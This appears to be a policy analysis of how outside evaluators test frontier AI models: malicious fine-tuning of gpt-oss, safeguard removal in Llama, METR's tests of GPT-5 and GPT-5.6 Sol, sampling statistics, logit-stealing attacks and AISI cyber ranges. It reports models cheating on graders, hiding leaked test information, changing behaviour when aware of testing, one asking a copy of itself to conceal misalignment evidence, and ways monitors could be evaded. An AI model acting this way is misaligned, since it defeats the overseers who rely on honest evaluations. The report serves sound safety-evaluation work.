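|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | about 20 (experts) | Above | Below |
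| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63 (80th-percentile expert), 80 (experts' most common answer) | Between the two | About level |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40 (average) | Above | Below |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54 (experts) | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36 (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. An outside evaluator with a helpful-only model and a browser would probably have seen most of that improvement without specialist training. In the UK institute's auditing game, however, removing refusals did not help.

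Specialist training had less effect. Debugging protocols was the model's weakest area, so the researchers had it practise on a set of deliberately broken ones, but it still fell short of the experts. They also trained it on 264 cybersecurity challenges. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges changed by no more than the margin of error, and it finished 3 percentage points behind o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals for anti-refusal training to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

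Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on private machines might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

The altered model was generally slightly stronger in biology than the other open-weight models. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The researchers had not given the other models the same malicious training, which may have exaggerated its lead.

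OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, and the company says the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The comparison with other open models was also a factor. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of releases could take open models past the High threshold without any single large step.

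The researchers may also have fallen short of the worst case. They had little specialist data, used simple tools and did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They have some evidence that restoring it would have had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for the closed model o4-mini, yet the two performed about equally well in biology after the same anti-refusal training.

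### What the outside reviewers received

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. According to METR (2025), they also saw transcripts from o4-mini after malicious fine-tuning, because OpenAI had tried the method on that model first. SecureBio also used benchmarks, biological design tasks and manual probing to test a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned.

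METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and a narrow brief. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. Of METR's 17 recommendations, OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own tally adds up to eight. Reviewers' advice still led to substantial changes. OpenAI added training data on protocol debugging, created a new test with material that is not online, and reported refusals separately from other failures.

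METR could check how hard OpenAI had pushed the model, but not how close the result came to the threshold for High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This is a serious gap because the argument relies heavily on the comparison with o3. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA was what kept o3 below High, then o3's classification depended heavily on one set of 108 questions about laboratory errors.

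Outsiders can at least repeat the test on an open-weight model after its release. By then it may be too late to prevent harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It also says auditors need full access to the weights and internal states.

### The safety gap in larger models

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, have measured how much safeguards hide in models that other developers had already published. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as the product of two rates:

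$$E = A \times C$$

$A$ is accuracy on WMDP's mild multiple-choice questions, and $C$ is the share of openly dangerous requests the model complies with. The safety gap is the difference in $E$ before and after someone removes the safeguards:

$$\text{safety gap} = E_{\text{without safeguards}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

The researchers tested five Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing the weights to suppress the internal signal that precedes a refusal. They did not use the second method on the largest model. Accuracy on biology questions rose with model size from about 55 to 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, but the altered ones complied with up to 95 per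 cent.

If the smallest and largest models both complied 95 per cent of the time after alteration, $E$ would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. For the released versions, $E$ mostly stayed below 0.05 at every size. Testing only those versions would have shown almost no change across the family, even though the knowledge concealed by the refusals grew with model size. Measured in points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, it doubled from about 30 in the smallest model to about 60 in the largest.

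The Llama results agree with OpenAI's finding that removing refusals accounts for much of the difference, but the measure is crude. A model that picks the right answer from four may be unable to give usable instructions, and the gpt-oss results show that a model's written knowledge can be much better than its laboratory troubleshooting. The two rates also come from different questions, so Dombrowski and colleagues warn that multiplying them could overstate the danger. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 30 points, although the loss was smaller in larger models and editing the weights caused almost none.

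The same growth with model size appeared in a second family, Qwen-2.5. Both families had fairly light safeguards, and two families are too few to establish a general rule.

### If an attacker could train a closed model

Most of the leading American models are closed: the developer keeps the weights and sells access. An attacker could still train one by stealing the weights or by buying fine-tuning from the developer. By this argument, if either is likely enough, a developer should test a closed model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

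Fine-tuning services have a poor record of keeping safeguards in place. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that fine-tuning ChatGPT-3.5, a closed model, on ten harmful examples made it answer most harmful prompts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes from such research that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness, because customers can fine-tune most commercial models.

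That overstates the exposure of the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the fine-tuning services on sale when GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were their developers' leading models. Google offered fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI offered only supervised fine-tuning for the older GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement learning for o4-mini, and Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older model.

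A fine-tuning customer also has less power than someone who has stolen the weights, because the provider can screen the training data, test the finished model, filter its answers and close the account. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such defenses can catch openly harmful data, but describes an attack with disguised data that defeated four of them on GPT-4. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists detecting disguised data reliably as an open problem. A developer that sells fine-tuning should therefore assume that some customers will remove the refusals, and test a version without them. It has less reason to assume that a customer could run a seven-figure training campaign while the developer is watching.

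A thief could run one. How much that matters depends on the chance $q$ that a capable attacker gets the weights:

$$R = (1-q)\,H_{\text{served}} + q\,H_{\text{stolen}}$$

Here $R$ is the expected harm, $H_{\text{served}}$ is the harm people could do through the ordinary product, and $H_{\text{stolen}}$ is the harm an attacker could do by training the model privately. Suppose $H_{\text{stolen}}$ is 100 times $H_{\text{served}}$. The possibility of theft then roughly triples the expected harm if $q$ is 2 per cent, but adds only a tenth if $q$ is 0.1 per cent. Worst-case fine-tuning helps to estimate $H_{\text{stolen}}$ but not $q$.

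Developers can fairly reply that they work hard to keep $q$ small. In 2024 Anthropic (2026) described plans to require several people's approval for access to weights, grant access only temporarily, and plant fake weights as traps for intruders. A company that treats every model as already stolen will overstate the danger of selling access to its models. A company can also withdraw a model it hosts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post otherwise critical of the company, describes biological and cyber misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything larger happens.

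The attackers most likely to steal a model's weights are also the best able to use them. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models with some dangerous abilities, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. A state that could place someone inside a frontier developer could easily afford a few million dollars for computing, though it might need the model less, since it may already employ biologists and hackers. Less wealthy thieves would face practical limits. The smaller gpt-oss runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, but Dombrowski and colleagues could not remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-weight Llama with their standard tools on eight H100 chips. They had to compress the model first, though the fine-tuning still needed only 51 examples.

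The argument that a closed model's weights are secure may also be circular. Anthropic's original policy, as Anthropic describes it, promised stricter protection against theft once a model passed certain levels of ability. Under a rule like that, the test result determines how well the company guards the weights. If the company skips worst-case training because the weights are secure, it may never learn that they need better protection. Security is therefore a weak reason to skip the test, though it is a good reason not to block a closed model's release on a worst-case score alone.

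### Which developers do this for closed models

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, reviewed what the leading companies had promised. Only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and its public reports didn't make clear whether it was doing so. One commenter, who worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it.

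The gpt-oss documents show that OpenAI had done a trial run of malicious fine-tuning on at least one closed model, o4-mini, which was also the model for which it sold reinforcement learning to customers. According to the model card, OpenAI had also made helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent. Those versions show what a model does without refusals, but not what an attacker could add through specialist training.

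*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and argues that the point of testing is to find an upper bound. Malicious fine-tuning comes closer to an upper bound, but because of the limits Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, their result could still be too low.

Anthropic treats model theft as a serious threat in its policies. In an earlier version, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, it expected models that could automate AI research to be protected against theft by states. But its testing has sometimes fallen well short of a worst case. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or choosing the best of several answers, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's capabilities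 was low.

Outside evaluators of a closed model cannot make up for this unless the developer lets them train the model. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, one of GPT-4's early outside testers says they could not fine-tune it. Instead, they tried to identify the mistakes that training would probably remove and corrected those by hand as the model worked. The tester hoped that in future they could "just do the fine-tuning" and see how the model performed without human help.

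## METR's tests of OpenAI models: reasoning traces, sampling settings and probabilities

METR seems to have tested two later OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without fine-tuning them either. But it was able to read some of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI gave it written answers to questions about their training.

METR's main measurement is the time horizon. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, METR uses 228 software tasks and records how long each takes a professional. It then has the model attempt them and fits a curve, which one can write as

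$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

### GPT-5: three weeks and a list of assurances

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's system card for the model says the work took three weeks. OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it asked for and let it see reasoning traces in some of the tests. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers.

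METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive outside human control. The time horizon alone could not support these conclusions, because a model hiding its abilities would also get a low score.

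METR used the reasoning traces to look for sandbagging. A monitor based on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. METR's staff also read some traces and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the automated review caught many cases of cheating.

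A clean reasoning trace is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to keep its plans out of the text. An evaluator can't tell this from the traces, so METR asked OpenAI. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had no evidence contradicting METR's main results. It also said it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. This last assurance partly substituted for fine-tuning, which would have let METR look for such an improvement itself.

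METR said the background information made it much more confident than it was during earlier pre-release tests, but it had to trust OpenAI that much of the information was accurate. In a November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied on a similar list, METR said it assumed the statements were true and did not verify them independently.

METR also acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have sandbagged its tests. It thought this was probably well beyond GPT-5, but said that more capable models might require stronger elicitation through fine-tuning. The test also came after the best time to act on a bad result, because the risks METR was studying arise when a developer uses a model internally or a thief steals its weights. Lucas Sato, who worked on the test, said METR had redacted the exact wording of the assurances and some longer extracts from the traces in the public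 report, but that this did not affect its conclusions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three scores

For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version. The name suggests that OpenAI had removed some safeguards, but METR's report doesn't say which. METR also had the raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The report doesn't mention log-probabilities or fine-tuning, or say how long METR had for the test.

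GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

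| Cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

An automatic grader gives full marks both to a program that solves the problem and to one that copies the hidden answer. METR needs a transcript of what the model did to tell them apart. The reasoning text can also show whether the model broke a rule by accident. METR found that earlier models were aware that their cheating went against what users wanted.

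The figures are so far apart because the time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and the model cheated on several of those. If METR counts those attempts as successes, the model fails too few tasks to establish the task length at which its success rate drops to half, and the estimate is far above the range METR considers reliable. If METR excludes them, it has no data for some of the most informative tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Cheating had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon rose only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted cheating as success.

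Using either extreme to judge danger is risky. A model that cheats on a task might also be able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low, while 270 hours implies software skills the model may not have. The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

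METR considered none of the three figures robust. On whether GPT-5.6 Sol would fully automate AI research, the reasoning traces mainly showed METR that its own measurement had failed. METR still concluded that the model would not, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says the informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, presumably including findings from the raw reasoning. METR warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

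### What a trace can miss

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour partly reassuring because it was easy to see. METR reasoned that if the model cheated openly, OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, monitoring its internal use of the model, and sharing the incidents it found. In some of these incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

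A later model with fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says that checking for this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not include.

For now, reading the reasoning still helps. Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute found monitors significantly more reliable when they read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. METR's 2025 research suggested that this works best when a model needs to reason in writing to make use of a clue. In those cases, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used the clue.

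It therefore matters how much a model can do without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, puts Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the top score on the test set. If it is about right, Astra could work out, without leaving any trace, some plans that would take a person half an hour.

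### Temperature and repeated sampling

Reasoning traces help evaluators interpret the answers they have seen, but a rare answer may never appear in a test. One influence on this is the temperature, $T$. For two possible next tokens $i$ and $j$ with raw scores $z_i$ and $z_j$, the odds are

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between a refusal and the first word of a dangerous answer, and picks the dangerous word once in 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. It would pick that word about once in a million times at a temperature of 0.5, and about once in 33 at a temperature of 2. An evaluator limited to a low temperature could therefore miss something that users at the normal setting would sometimes get. An evaluator who raises the temperature to find rare answers must return to the normal setting to measure how often users would get them.

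If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 samples give a chance of only about 10 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the evaluator needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

With a million similar requests a day, users would see the behaviour about 100 times daily.

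Real rates can be this low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. An evaluator would need some 35,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation. OpenAI made the forecast by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5. Outside evaluators don't normally have real conversations to use, so even with unlimited sampling they may be testing the wrong prompts.

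By the same formula, an evaluator who sees no instances of a behaviour in $n$ samples can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. For METR's 789 GPT-5 runs, that limit is about 0.4 per cent, or one run in 260, if the monitor catches every case of sandbagging, and twice that if it catches only half.

Small samples can also hide abilities. In OpenAI's tests of an earlier system, ChatGPT agent, it failed all 16 attempts at a simulated network attack. In a later round it succeeded once in 30 attempts. If the true success rate is one in 30, 16 attempts will all fail 58 per cent of the time, so the earlier result was no surprise. At that rate, an attacker with 12 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

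Evaluators can draw many samples more cheaply if the interface lets them request several answers at once. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's interface had no setting for this, so METR's harness used more tokens for each action. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, although the gains beyond 5 million were modest. The missing setting seems to have raised METR's costs without making its results less accurate.

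### When log-probabilities save work

Log-probabilities can replace sampling for answers longer than one token too. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Suppose a dangerous answer has ten tokens, and the model assigns each one a probability of 0.4 given the preceding tokens. The whole answer then has a probability of $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. If the interface lets the evaluator submit the answer and returns the ten log-probabilities, one query can replace 30,000 samples.

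Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities also make ordinary scores more precise. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 70 per cent of the time, a single sample shows only a right or wrong answer, while the log-probabilities show the 70 per cent. Sampling each of 100 such questions once would add a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Log-probabilities remove this error, but not the uncertainty about whether the evaluator chose good questions.

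Log-probabilities work best for short, predictable answers. A model can word the same harmful advice in many ways, and the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability of the advice. The evaluator also needs the right prompt. A behaviour might appear in one of 10,000 conversations because one unusual request triggers it every time, and log-probabilities for the other 9,999 requests would give little sign of it.

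They help less when a model reasons before answering. Its answer depends on the reasoning text $r$, so the evaluator would need to add up over every possible trace:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

There are far too many possible traces to do this. A single query shows $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer after one particular trace, and by then the reasoning has often determined the answer. Suppose the model decides to give a dangerous answer in one trace out of 10,000. After almost any other trace, the log-probabilities will make that answer look practically impossible. The evaluator again has to sample about 30,000 traces, each of which uses far more tokens than a short answer. For an agent that uses 5 million tokens per attempt, 30,000 attempts would take 150 billion tokens.

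If the reasoning leaves the answer somewhat open, averaging the probabilities computed from log-probabilities over many traces still gives a more precise estimate than counting answers. But for current reasoning models, an evaluator who has to choose would usually do better to ask for the reasoning text and a large sampling allowance than for log-probabilities.

### How long the model may think

The reasoning budget limits how much text a model can write before it answers. A larger budget often raises the chance of success on each attempt but leaves fewer tokens for further attempts. Suppose an attacker has $B$ tokens in total and lets the model use $b$ tokens per attempt, with a success rate of $p(b)$. The chance of at least one success is

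$$1 - (1 - p(b))^{B/b}$$

With 100,000 tokens, an attacker could make 100 attempts of 1,000 tokens each or 10 attempts of 10,000. If each short attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and each long one 30 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 87 per cent with short attempts and 97 per cent with long ones, so the attacker should prefer long attempts. If each short attempt instead has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success rises to over 99 per cent, and short attempts are better. An evaluator needs to test several token budgets to find out which case applies. The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easy when breaking into a server but may be hard with a laboratory protocol.

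OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 plots results across levels of reasoning effort. In an August update, OpenAI says it tests ability at the maximum effort to get an upper bound. It says it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting because that reflects the vast majority of use. An outside evaluator who can't change the setting can properly check only one of these claims.

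The public interface may not offer the highest setting. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5 at a verbosity, or length of output, above the "high" option it sold to customers. Length may have affected test results in that model family. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did better than GPT-5-thinking on simulated network attacks, and OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model typically produced shorter outputs.

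### What log-probabilities give away

Developers object that log-probabilities can expose a model's design. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this was a real risk for the models of the time. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g$, by a matrix $W$ to produce a raw score for each token:

$$z = W g$$

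If the model has 4,096 internal numbers and 32,000 possible tokens, the 32,000 scores cannot all vary independently. Once an attacker collects more than 4,096 sets of scores from different prompts, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find $h$, the model's width, from the point where this starts, and width often correlates with the model's total size.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. With a large enough bias $B$, an attacker could push token $i$ into the top five and compare its log-probability, $y_i$, with that of the model's usual first choice, $R$:

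$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The attacker could recover the full set of scores by repeating this for other tokens. Carlini and colleagues spent under \$20 to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, which OpenAI asked them not to publish.

The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. The attack is evidence of how such values can leak, but it doesn't describe what works today, because OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of it. Still, companies keep their models' sizes secret from competitors, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator working for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another.

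Carlini and colleagues could also carry out the attack with the bias setting alone, though at greater cost, so withholding log-probabilities was not enough to stop it. All their attacks needed the bias setting. A developer could therefore give evaluators log-probabilities and withhold the bias setting, though the researchers caution that other settings might leak the same information. A developer could also add noise to the scores, but that would make the evaluator's measurements less precise.

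Without the bias setting, a list of the top five tokens will often leave out the one-in-10,000 token the evaluator is looking for. Letting evaluators submit a text and get back its log-probabilities would help more. OpenAI once offered this to customers and later removed it. Bringing it back would make the attack possible again in principle, but the attacker would need scores for more than $h$ tokens on more than $h$ prompts. For a model with a width of 4,096, that is about 17 million scores, while an evaluator checking a ten-token answer on 10,000 prompts needs 100,000.

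A developer could set a cap between those numbers. Carlini and colleagues point out that such limits are awkward for a public service, because attackers can open many accounts and the company would have to track everyone's queries. Both problems are much easier to manage with a single known evaluator under contract.

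## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges: tools, scaffolding and computing budgets

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a model on its best-known simulated cyberattack, a single attempt can use 100 million tokens. By comparison, drawing 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each uses 30 million. At AISI's scale, a model's score depends heavily on how many attempts the evaluator can run and how long each one may last.

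### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI began testing models' hacking skills in 2023 by questioning them in chat. It moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and then to cyber ranges, which are practice networks that an attacker must work through machine by machine. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

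On the range, the model has to carry out an attack, not just explain how it works as a chatbot would. It issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. If it had only one try at each of the 32 steps, it would need a success rate of about 96 per cent per step to have a 30 per cent chance of completing them all. In practice, an agent can often recover from a mistake, as long as it has tokens left.

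AISI gives the model access to the network, as if an intruder had already got in, and tells it to attack. In spring 2026, AISI gave the newest models ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI does not penalise the model for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

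The institute counts how many attempts reach the end of a range and averages the number of steps completed. The average can distinguish between two models that never finish, but it gives easy and hard steps the same weight. Evaluators also need to read the transcripts, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The results of April and May 2026

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos.

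| Model | Reported | Attempts finished | 95 per cent interval for the true rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60 |

The April version of Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. Most of that difference comes from the three Mythos attempts that finished. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos completed, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. An evaluator who saw only those seven attempts would have reported a modest improvement.

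AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April version of Mythos never finished it and got stuck in the ordinary office IT section. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do. An evaluator who tests one checkpoint before release may therefore also need access to later ones.

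### How much ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples. If a model finishes a share $\hat p$ of $n$ attempts, the plausible range for its true success rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. For 3 successes in 10, the range is about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, it is about 31 to 83 per cent.

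The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap a great deal. If both versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37 per cent of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes real progress more likely, but the scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence for it by themselves. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

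Small samples matter even more when a model fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so an evaluator who can afford only three attempts could easily report that the model cannot complete the attack. AISI ran only five attempts each for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex at the full budget. None finished, but zero in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 per cent. The number of steps they completed is more informative, but the count of finished attempts alone can't rule out a dangerous model.

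The number of attempts therefore matters as much in an access agreement as the model version. An evaluator who gets a model without safeguards but funding for only three runs may be unable to tell whether the model can do the task.

### What a smaller budget would have hidden

AISI publishes curves that show how performance changes as a model uses more tokens. On The Last Ones, the newest models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Mythos to improve further with a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have recorded no completed attacks, and the April result for Mythos would have looked like only an improvement in the average number of steps completed.

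Similar gains appear on what AISI calls its narrow tasks, which test one hacking skill at a time. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt, and once AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too.

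The token limit also changes estimates of the time horizon, which AISI measures at an 80 per cent success rate instead of METR's usual 50. For the best recent models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

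These gains become expensive. On its narrow tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If $S(B)$ is the success rate with budget $B$, and $b$ is the gain from one doubling, then

$$S(B) \approx S(B_0) + b\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 25 points at the same rate would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion per attempt.

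*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that limits on turns or time can make a curve level off, so that a model wrongly seems to have stopped improving.

The 2026 paper adds that interpreting a flat curve requires knowing what the test allowed the model to do. For example, if an agent uses 20,000 tokens per turn and the software stops it after 100 turns, the run ends at 2 million tokens, even if the official budget is larger.

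Time limits became a practical problem with AISI's harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. Both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A 24-hour limit would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs.

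The results are also limited because a configuration mistake started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, and nobody was responding to alerts. The number of runs is less of a concern. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older model in all 11. By the Wilson formula, a true success rate below about 75 per cent is unlikely for either model in that set-up.

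### Scaffolds and tools

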